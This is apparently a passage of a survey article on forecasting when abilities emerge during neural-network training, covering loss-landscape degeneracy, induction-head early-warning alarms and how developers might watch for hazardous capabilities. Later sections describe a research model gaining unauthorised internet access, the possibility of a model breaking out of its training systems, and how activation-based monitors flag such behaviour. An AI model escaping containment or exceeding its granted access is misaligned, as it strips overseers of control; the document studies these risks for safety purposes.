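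Around a minimum, take all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant and a possible logarithmic factor is left out. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, then λ = 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the first area a hundredfold but the second only tenfold, because the second landscape has more nearly flat ground near the bottom.

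A parameter with an ordinary quadratic effect adds 1/2 to λ, and an unused parameter adds nothing, so λ is roughly half the number of parameters the network uses. Steepness does not affect λ, since w² and 100w² both add 1/2.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ by taking short random walks from the parameters at each checkpoint. Each step of a walk combines random noise, a pull towards lower loss and a pull back to the starting point. The estimate is

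λ̂ = k × (average loss on the walk − loss at the starting point),

where k is a constant that depends on the settings of the walk. If the ground is flat in many directions, the walk rarely climbs far and the estimate is low. For a language model with only 3 million parameters, this took about 200 GPU-hours over all the checkpoints. With fewer walks, they later cut the cost to about two hours per run on one of Google's AI chips.

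The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training is usually not at one. The researchers acknowledge this. They still obtained stable estimates, but they cannot explain theoretically why the method works.

They expected λ to reveal stages because of a result about Bayesian inference, in which one starts with many candidate solutions and weighs them by how well they fit the data. With n examples, the favoured solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

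nL + λ log n,

where L is its loss. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 5 higher. The simple solution is favoured until about 4,170 examples, and then the complicated one takes over. Network training is not Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy. Even if the formula applied exactly, a forecaster would need the loss and λ of the next solution before the network had found it.

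### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve of λ̂ levelled off, then looked for other changes in the same periods. They studied the small language model and a transformer with 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression. In each problem, the regression model saw input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, plus noise, and had to predict the next output.

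| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predictions came to match 2-gram statistics |
| Language | 900–6,500 | The model began to use word positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads came to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model made better use of earlier text |
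| Regression | 0–1,000 | The model learned to predict about zero every time, the best guess without using the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | The model learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Predictions improved for typical inputs but got worse for unusually large ones |

Each model also had a final stage in which the researchers found no significant change. Other seeds gave similar divisions.

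The last row shows why it is useful to search for stages without a list of concepts chosen beforehand. The model became less reliable on unusual inputs while it kept improving on typical ones, so the ordinary loss would not have revealed the problem. During this period λ̂ fell sharply, perhaps because many parameters in one part of the network shrank to zero and stopped mattering.

Despite the paper's title, the evidence shows that degeneracy changes at the same time as the network, not that it drives the network's changes. The researchers leave the causal question to later work. Where the boundaries fall also depends on checkpoint spacing, how much one smooths the curve, and how flat it must be to count as level.

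The method detects a stage boundary only after the curve has levelled off, and it does not identify the ability involved. To interpret the stages, Hoogland and colleagues used measures of 2-gram statistics and induction heads, which they knew to look for from earlier research. They also expect only large changes to show up in λ̂. One earlier sign of induction heads appeared during the second language stage, when the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work on the same part of the activations, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But to notice this during training, someone would have had to know which heads to watch.

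### Breakthroughs that a smooth loss curve hides

A smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden drops at different times, as in the quanta model of Michaud and colleagues. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to recover the separate drops by dividing the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they split the movement of the parameters into movements along particular directions. The change in loss on example x that comes from movement along direction b is approximately

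(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b),

with a correction for curvature. The researchers chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. For each direction, they then grouped the examples whose loss changed at similar times, on the assumption that such examples need the same skill.

One test of the method used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position (units, tens and so on), but did not isolate the digits that required carrying a one. Those digits made up at most 51% of any group, compared with 97% of the purest group from the new method. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which produces a set of groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce a pure one. More than a third of the new method's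 groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened, while none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did.

The researchers also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions along which average loss fell during training, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for instance, consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The automatic labels used only parts of speech and nearby words, so they would not have described a group that shared a topic or a kind of reasoning.

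This method is also applied after training, since it groups complete loss curves and discards directions along which the loss ended higher than it began. It can reveal a skill that nobody had listed, but only if someone recognises what the examples in a group have in common. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps in the addition experiment and note that such frequent checkpoints may not be feasible for larger models.

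### Signals that come before a change

Two studies from 2026 looked for internal signals that arrive before a change in performance. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, asks when a network's activations have spread out enough to form separate groups. Yang describes the activations with several round clouds that all start at the same central point. The precision β is 1 divided by the variance of a cloud. The clouds begin to move apart when β exceeds

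βc = 1 / (largest variance of the activations in any direction).

If the largest variance of the activations is 4, clouds with a variance of 5 stay together, but clouds with a variance of 3 separate because they are too narrow to cover the activations from the centre. The signal is the ratio β/βc, which passes 1 when the clouds begin to separate. Calculating it requires no labels or list of concepts.

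Yang tested the signal on grokking in transformers that learned addition modulo 97. The table gives averages for three seeds.

| Training set-up | Signal passes 1 | Network generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 1.0 | step 37 | step 8,900 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | step 36 | step 38,150 |
| Weight decay 1.0, with more training examples | step 54 | step 1,250 |
| No weight decay | step 36 | not within 50,000 steps |

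The signal came thousands of steps early in some runs, but it appeared at nearly the same time whether the network generalised soon, late or not at all. It would have been a false alarm in every run without weight decay. Yang proposes combining it with a formula in which the delay is proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, but developers choose the weight decay before training, so they could apply the formula without the signal. Yang reports that the formula fits within about 10% at every setting, yet at a weight decay of 0.2 it gives 65,000 steps, while the observed average was 88,000. The circuit-based measures of Nanda and colleagues do change as the solution forms, but they require someone to know the solution.

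In an image network, the signal deviated from its normal course about eight epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy did. One deviation came before a fall in accuracy and another before a rise, so the signal didn't predict the direction of the change. Yang ran each condition once and chose the thresholds afterwards.

The "lottery" in the title concerns training a sparse autoencoder on a finished language model. Yang measured how consistently each feature responded to one part of speech. Features that scored in the top tenth after 5% of the autoencoder's training ended with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance. Early scores therefore helped predict which dictionary features would be easy to interpret, but not what a language model would learn next, because the language model was no longer training.

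Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, give up the search for unknown concepts in return for a more specific signal. They start with 12 chosen concepts, such as parts of speech, and use probes to find the directions that represent each one. They then calculate what fraction of the loss gradient lies in those directions. The gradient shows which changes in the activations would affect the loss most. If a concept's directions make up 1% of the space but contain 4% of the squared gradient, the score is

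log₂(4%/1%) = 2.

Subtracting the score for a control task with random labels gives a measure called Concept Energy. A high value means that predictions are especially sensitive to the directions that represent the concept, but it does not show that the model uses the concept.

The researchers compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in probe accuracy. The peak came first for 11 of 12 concepts in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and for 9 of 12 in one with 1 billion. But nearly half the curves for individual layers had several peaks, and choosing the first one favours an earlier training step. The counts fell to 8 and 7 when the researchers used the highest peak instead, and to 4 in both models when they used the step at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated.

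The comparison with the model's answers matters more for warning of a new skill. On subject-verb agreement in the smaller model, Concept Energy peaked at about step 357, and the accuracy of the model's answers rose fastest at about step 1,414. The usable warning is shorter than this gap, because an observer cannot recognise a peak until at least the next checkpoint, and the step count roughly doubled from one checkpoint to the next. Probe accuracy rose fastest at about step 297, so an ordinary probe would have given about as much notice.

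Wang and colleagues choose the concept in advance, so the signal indicates which ability may be coming. It can't warn of an ability nobody has thought of, and they tested it against the model's behaviour only for agreement and n-gram statistics. Neither they nor Yang made forecasts during training and then counted the successes and false alarms, as Howe has done with other signals.

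## Induction heads: a capability whose arrival was forecast

Howe's main forecasts concern induction heads, the attention heads that let a transformer continue a sequence it has already seen. They make a good test case because researchers know how they work, what they depend on and roughly when in training they appear.

### How two heads copy a sequence

If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, "Dursley" is a good guess for the word after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens.

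An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from every earlier one, and attends most to the positions whose keys fit the query. A single head that searched for A would find the earlier A, but the network needs the token after it. The solution takes two heads in different layers. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces them on the sequence a b c a b, where the right prediction is c:

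1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the activations. The position of c now carries the information "preceded by b".
2. At the final b, an induction head in a later layer looks for a position marked "preceded by b", and finds c.
3. The induction head copies c to the output, which makes c more likely as the next token.

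None of these steps depends on what the tokens mean, so researchers can test for induction heads with random tokens. They give the model a random sequence twice. For each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly a head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. (A loss 0.4 nats lower means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. The models also started to make a new kind of mistake. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley",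 they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

One-layer transformers went through neither change, since they have no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head. To test this explanation, the researchers let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key of token j = s × (key of token j) + (1 − s) × (key of token j − 1),

where training sets s between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. This is strong evidence that one-layer models had lacked only information about the previous token, and that waiting for it had delayed the deeper ones.

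Olsson's group also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared 12 language models and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on other heads, which produce function vectors, though many of these begin as induction heads. Howe therefore forecasts a narrow skill, continuing a repeated sequence, although the paper calls it a capability.

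### Which part forms first

For most of the 91 skills that Emmy Liu's group tested, nobody knows whether one depends on another. For induction heads, the dependence follows from how the circuit works, because an induction head needs some source of information about the previous token. But Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an exception in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the position of the previous A and the induction head attends to the position after it. Someone who monitored only previous-token heads could miss this mechanism.

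The dependence also doesn't determine the timing, since two parts that need each other could develop at the same time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that three parameters behind the circuit always emerge in the same order in a simplified transformer. But *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes another simplified transformer that learned "top-down", first learning what to copy, which then allowed it to learn where to attend.

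Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer to label an image by finding a matching example earlier in the sequence. From the first step, they fixed some of its activations at ideal values and watched the rest of the circuit form. Even with a perfect previous-token attention pattern, the loss stayed on a plateau and then fell suddenly, much as it did in normal training. When they supplied the whole output of the first layer, the fall was sharper, lasting about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly from the start only when they supplied everything except the copying step, though it fell almost as smoothly when they supplied everything except the matching of queries to keys.

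A previous-token head is necessary for an induction circuit but not sufficient, and how long the other parts take to form depends on the data. Adding more possible labels slowed only the learning of copying, while adding more image classes slowed only the learning of matching. Either change could lengthen the time between the appearance of the previous-token head and that of the skill.

### A date from the training settings

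Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to predict the date before training begins. They trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters and varied two settings, the number of passages in each training step (the batch size, B) and the number of tokens in each passage (the context size, C). They also included six Pythia models. For each model, they found the step U at which the best induction head's score began its steep rise. Across 35 models, it was approximately

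U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

According to this formula, doubling the batch size brings the date forward by 23% in steps, though the model has read 55% more text by then. Model size had no significant effect. The researchers trained six of the combinations with three seeds each, which gives a rough check:

| Batch size | Context size | Step from the formula | Average observed step |
|---|---|---|---|
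| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula captures most of the 25-fold variation in observed dates, but its worst error is more than a third. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed dates, both measured in tokens. This makes the formula look somewhat better than it is, because converting steps to tokens multiplies both dates by the same known number. A harder test fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in steps, which is still very good for a forecast that uses only two settings.

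The text must also contain enough repetition. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. In artificial text where 10% of the tokens had occurred earlier in the passage, the heads formed only if a repeated token was followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time. If the text has enough repetition, the particular passages seem to matter little. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples most helpful to induction heads occur evenly throughout training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window when the heads normally appear.

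Since the formula uses only settings, it gives the same date for every seed. In the six combinations above, the typical variation between seeds ranged from 2% to 16%. Predicting that variation requires a measurement from the run itself.

### Thirty runs of one recipe

Howe, working alone with a single graphics card, first looked at public checkpoints. In five Pythia models, the previous-token score was about ten times its baseline after 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could hardly copy. They copied well by the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. The previous-token score also rose before copying improved in two generations of OLMo models. But Howe found that the first-generation OLMo model still copied poorly at 8 billion tokens, which fits poorly with the formula. Aoyama and colleagues had thought that OLMo had probably passed the transition by its first public checkpoint, at 4 billion.

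There was only one run of each recipe among these public models, so they could not show whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds. Howe therefore trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token influences the next and sequences often repeat. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their seeds. The other 15 could not learn to copy, because ten trained on a version of the language without repetition and five had only one layer. Any alarm in these 15 would be false.

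The alarm went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10. Copying counted as having arrived when a model's advantage on repeated random sequences was at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. It arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to arrival. The rank correlation between the alarm step and the arrival step was 0.977. The alarm reduced the uncertainty about when copying would arrive from 1,750 steps, the full range of arrival times, to 300 steps.

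Howe compared this with an alarm based on the training loss, choosing the loss threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. The loss ranked the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in one case it came 25 steps too late. The loss alarm detected an arrival that was already under way, so a high rank correlation is not enough to show that a signal gives warning. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, and reports that plan as a mistake. The small early improvements in copying were almost uncorrelated with the arrival date (−0.03).

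The 15 runs that could not learn to copy produced no false alarms. The ten without repetition were an easier test than Howe had intended. Howe had planned for previous-token heads to form in those runs, where they could trigger a false alarm, but none formed because a network could learn that version of the language without them.

### Intervals and new recipes

Howe forecast that copying would arrive 975 steps after the alarm, and used split-conformal prediction to give the forecast a margin of error. Howe used half of the 30 runs to measure the errors of such forecasts. The standard version of the method ranks the n errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 15 runs, that is position 15, the largest error. An interval that extends this far on either side of the forecast should contain the true arrival step at least 90% of the time, provided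 that new runs come from the same recipe. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the arrival step in all 15 remaining runs.

Developers change their recipes constantly, so the proviso matters. Howe tested the forecasts on three new recipes, each time publishing the complete rule before training the models, then scoring it once.

| What changed | Forecast interval | Arrivals inside it | False alarms |
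|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | 0 |

These results are good, but the samples are small. If the intervals contained only 70% of arrivals, ten out of ten would still fall inside them about 3% of the time, and five out of five about 17% of the time.

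The third test used a different rule because Howe had by then broken the first one. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and arrival about 2.3 times as long, so a fixed offset of 975 steps would have been far too short. But the alarm itself also came later in those runs, and the ratio between the two dates changed much less. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to arrival, which gives

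arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step.

The percentage ranged from 74% to 90%. Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the runs, so it needed a separate test.

The ratio applies to more recipes than the fixed offset but is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed offset puts the arrival of copying between steps 6,325 and 6,625, and the ratio puts it between steps 6,105 and 7,480. The ratio's interval is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750-step spread of the original 30 arrivals, so it adds little to the record of past runs for a familiar recipe. It is more useful for a new recipe, where nobody knows even roughly when copying will arrive.

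Nobody has explained why the ratio is about 1.19. Howe suggests that induction heads have to compete with other patterns the network could learn. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) provides some independent support for such competition. The transformers in that study first learned to count single tokens in the context, and there was evidence that this simpler solution may delay the induction solution.

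### A language that fools the alarm

In the first artificial language, a previous-token head was useful only for copying repeated sequences. Howe then built a language in which it also helped with ordinary predictions, because the next token depended partly on the token before the current one. Ten of the runs in this language could not learn to copy. All ten still formed previous-token heads and set off the alarm, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted these false alarms in writing before training the models.

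The solution was to require both a high previous-token score and some early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint. Early improvement in copying alone also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Requiring both signals gave no false alarms in the ten runs that could not learn to copy. In ten runs that did learn to copy, the combined signal appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the capability arrived, and the order in which it appeared across runs exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy.

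The combined alarm lacks part of the advantage of an internal precursor, because it can't go off until the model has begun to show a little of the behaviour. It also solves only one problem, and other languages might fool it in other ways. Howe reports that the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in the 33 runs that could not learn to copy. With that many runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The combined alarm was also the appropriate version only in the language designed to fool the simple one. A developer who didn't know which kind of language a model was learning would need to use the combined alarm from the start.

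### Failures on the grokking benchmark

Howe developed these methods on 466 earlier runs of networks that grok, generalising long after they have memorised the training data. Some networks learned modular arithmetic and others learned to recognise handwritten digits. In many of the runs, Howe had intervened to change how long the network took to generalise, by a factor of up to about 100. One intervention encouraged the network to represent a + b and b + a in the same way. According to a companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), all 15 networks with this intervention generalised, typically 2.7 times sooner. Another intervention held the overall size of the parameters constant.

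Forecasting worked well when the new runs resembled the old ones. On the digit networks, combining signals gave a median lead time of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, and 18,000 steps on fresh runs.

The same approach failed when Howe fitted the alarm on ordinary runs and applied it to runs with interventions. An alarm based on the size of the parameters gave no lead time, because the interventions had broken the usual link between that size and generalisation. The combination of signals also failed, because it had avoided false alarms by checking features that the interventions changed. A simpler probe of what the network represented still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of lead time, but was more prone to false alarms. The best compromise was to add a condition on parameter size that came from earlier research on how grokking works and was not fitted to these runs, which kept a lead time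 of 12,400 steps.

Thresholds fitted on either arithmetic or digits did not work on the other. On arithmetic, no alarm could keep false alarms within a 5% limit, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before generalising.

The most promising signal, which needed no labels and had given a lead time of 34,200 steps in validation, failed completely on fresh runs. It raised false alarms, and Howe found that it had largely been detecting the interventions rather than the approach of generalisation.

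### What a warning should have to show

Howe argues that anyone who proposes an early warning should report both its lead time and its false-alarm rate. The loss curve shows why the lead time is needed, and the language that set off a false alarm shows why the false-alarm rate is. Measuring that rate requires runs in which the capability cannot form, including some in which the precursor is useful for another reason. A run that stopped too early doesn't count, because the capability might have appeared with more training. The forecaster should also fix the warning rule before the test runs begin.

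The event needs to be defined by an absolute threshold. Howe twice used a relative threshold, half of a run's best score, and both times a few extreme values late in training made the dates unreliable.

Howe's minimum of five runs without the capability, in both the fitting and the test data, is too low to establish a false-alarm rate. An alarm with a 45% false-alarm rate would still stay silent in all five runs about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would require 59 such runs with no false alarms.

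Researchers have tested few warning signals against even the weaker standard. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, because researchers study the finished network and then look for precursors in old checkpoints. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) is a recent exception, which tests an alarm for models that become broadly harmful during further training. The alarm's false-positive rate was only 2%, but it seldom gave advance warning. In the 24 runs where the alarm went off and the model became harmful, the alarm came before the harmful behavior in four, at the same step in 16 and after it in four.

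Howe's three tests on new recipes are among the clearest evidence that researchers can forecast when a skill will arrive in an individual run. The tests cover only one skill, in two-layer networks on artificial languages, and the predictions are publicly recorded in Howe's own repository rather than an outside registry. They also relied on a precursor that other researchers had already found by analyzing the finished circuit, which nobody has done for most capabilities.

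A developer with only one very large run can't measure the ratio across seeds, and would have to use one measured on smaller models. In the tests on new recipes, Howe increased the network's width only from 256 to 320, so the ratio could be quite different in a model thousands of times larger.

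## Hazardous capabilities: what an order of learning could warn of

Some capabilities could cause severe harm if people misused them or a model used them outside anyone's control. Examples include breaking into well-protected computer systems without human help and guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers such risks when a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

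If such a capability depends on simpler abilities, a developer could place it after its prerequisites in the order of learning, watch for them at successive checkpoints, and test the model more closely or pause training when they appear. Kendiukhov argues that monitoring of this kind would move safety work from auditing finished models to governing training while it happens. Barez and colleagues describe a general procedure with four steps:

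1. Measure a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, such as the score on a skill or the strength of an internal precursor.
2. Decide in advance what range is acceptable and how to respond if the measurement leaves it.
3. If it does, change the training data or method, or return to an earlier checkpoint and resume from there.
4. Test the model again to make sure that the unwanted capability has gone and does not come back as training continues.

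Researchers have demonstrated these steps separately, but no published system carries out all four at scale.

### Why ruling out is easier than predicting

Suppose 10 of 100 training runs end with a hazardous capability. A prerequisite for it appears in all 10, and in 30 other runs that never acquire the capability.

| | Hazard arrives | Hazard never arrives | Chance of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
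| Prerequisite appears | 10 runs | 30 runs | 25% |
| Prerequisite never appears | 0 runs | 60 runs | 0% |

An alarm based on the prerequisite would go off in 40 runs and be right in 10 of them. That is still informative, because it raises the chance of the capability from 10% to 25%. But in the 60 runs without the prerequisite, the chance falls to zero. A model can't have a capability without its prerequisites, but it can easily have them and never combine them. It may also have gained the prerequisite for an unrelated reason, as in the artificial language where Howe's simple alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn to copy.

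OpenAI acknowledges a similar asymmetry in some of its own tests. They can help show that a model has not reached a dangerous threshold, but passing them does not necessarily mean that it has.

The reassurance holds only if the hazardous capability really requires the prerequisite. If 2 of the 10 hazardous runs got there by another route, the alarm would stay silent in 62 runs, 2 of them hazardous. The chance of the hazard when the alarm is silent would then be 3%, which is high for something that could kill many people. Past runs may not reveal the other route. Even if 26% of hazardous runs bypassed the prerequisite, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that ten hazardous runs in a row all showed it.

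A plausible breakdown of a task into components is not enough to show that the components are prerequisites. Emmy Liu's group found that language models learned composite tasks before at least one supposed component in more than a quarter of cases. Removing the prerequisite and showing that the model never learns the capability would be much better evidence, but nobody is likely to run that experiment on a frontier model.

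If the prerequisite is absent at step 50,000, so is the hazard, but both could appear by step 60,000. A developer can rely on a negative result until the next test only if they know that the delay between the prerequisite and the hazard is longer than the interval between tests.

Using several prerequisites reduces false alarms. Suppose the hazard also requires a second ability, which appears in a third of the harmless runs independently of the first. Both would then appear in only 10 of the 90 harmless runs, and an alarm that required both would be correct half the time. The absence of either ability would still rule out the hazard. But at least one prerequisite must be an ability that models still lack. Every frontier model can already write programs and explain textbook biology, so an alarm based on those abilities would go off in every run.

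An alarm that is right 25% of the time may be good enough, depending on the response to it. If every alarm led to a two-week pause, the 40 alarms would delay training by 80 weeks, or eight weeks for each real hazard. If an alarm led first to a few days of closer testing, false alarms would cause much less delay. Barez and colleagues describe similar reasoning by Biderman's group, who tried to forecast which training passages a language model would memorise. The group argued for missing as few of these passages as possible, because a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute, whereas a missed passage can mean training a full model that leaks it.

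### When OpenAI tests, and when it pauses

Under its governance framework, OpenAI may assess risks at any time during development or after release, but it always runs a set of tests before deployment. These tests are proxies, with scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a new tier of capability. If a model reaches such a score, the company also considers evidence from expert testers and more expensive outside evaluations. The framework's description of this process does not tie tests to particular points in a training run.

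OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards as soon as a model in development reaches Critical, the most dangerous level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the training after pretraining that rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. The reasons included the preliminary evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that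 Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

The tests revealed the capability before release, but only once the model had it. That may be early enough to prevent misuse by outsiders, who can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. It is not early enough if a model might break out of the systems in which it is training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company did not say in either case that a prerequisite had prompted it to act.

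OpenAI's monitoring system is the nearest thing to continuous observation. The company now requires it for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, in models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. Small classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed for the activity it covers. The system could stop an incident in progress, but it does not track which abilities the model has gained or predict which it will gain next.

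Safety cases may become a more suitable place for such a record. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In it, a developer could list the hazard's prerequisites, the latest test of each, and the evidence that the hazard needs them.

### Smaller models, fine-tuning and loss

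Besides prerequisites, smaller models are a possible source of warning. Before a large run, a developer can train a series of them, plot their scores on a task against size or loss, and extend the curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data of this kind and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. These were ordinary benchmarks with plenty of data, so developers have little reason to expect a better success rate for hazardous capabilities.

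In their 2024 paper *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues proposed a way to use small models to predict when larger ones will gain an ability. A small model that fails at a task when simply prompted may succeed after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that task, and more examples allow weaker models to succeed. The researchers measured how the amount of fine-tuning data changed the point at which the ability appeared, fitted a curve, and extrapolated it to almost no fine-tuning data.

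As a made-up example, suppose a model pretrained with 10 units of computing power needs 10,000 examples to learn a task, one with 20 units needs 1,000, and one with 40 units needs 100. Each doubling of computing power cuts the number of examples tenfold, so learning the task from ten examples, few enough to fit in a prompt, should take about 80 units. The developer can make this forecast without pretraining any model with more than 40 units.

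According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning small models could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is far enough ahead to be useful, and the method tests the ability itself rather than a supposed prerequisite. But it worked only in some cases, and on standard benchmarks. To forecast a hazardous ability this way, a developer would need many examples of the dangerous task and would create a small model that could perform it. Fine-tuning on a harmless task avoids both problems, but then the forecast is about the harmless task.

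Pretraining loss is easier to forecast than most individual abilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, for developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss. They would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Such limits don't require a list of hazards or prerequisites, so they could slow development before a danger that nobody has thought of.

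Loss is limited as a warning because nobody knows which hazardous capability appears at which value. Du and colleagues found that examination scores began to rise at about the same loss in three models, but they identified that value after training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. A developer could use loss to decide when to test and prerequisites to decide what to test for.

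### Less time between models

The same data suggest that there may be less calendar time to act. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a fall that used to take a year takes about 51 days.

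If hazardous capabilities appear at particular losses, testers now have much less time to learn from one model before the next is ready. But this may overstate the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once, in which case the fast rate may not last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

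Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two broad indices of capability show no acceleration to match the break in the loss trend. To explain the gap, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, but they present this only as a hypothesis. So we can't infer a sevenfold cut in warning time from a sevenfold change in loss.

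### Hacking tests and a filtered training set

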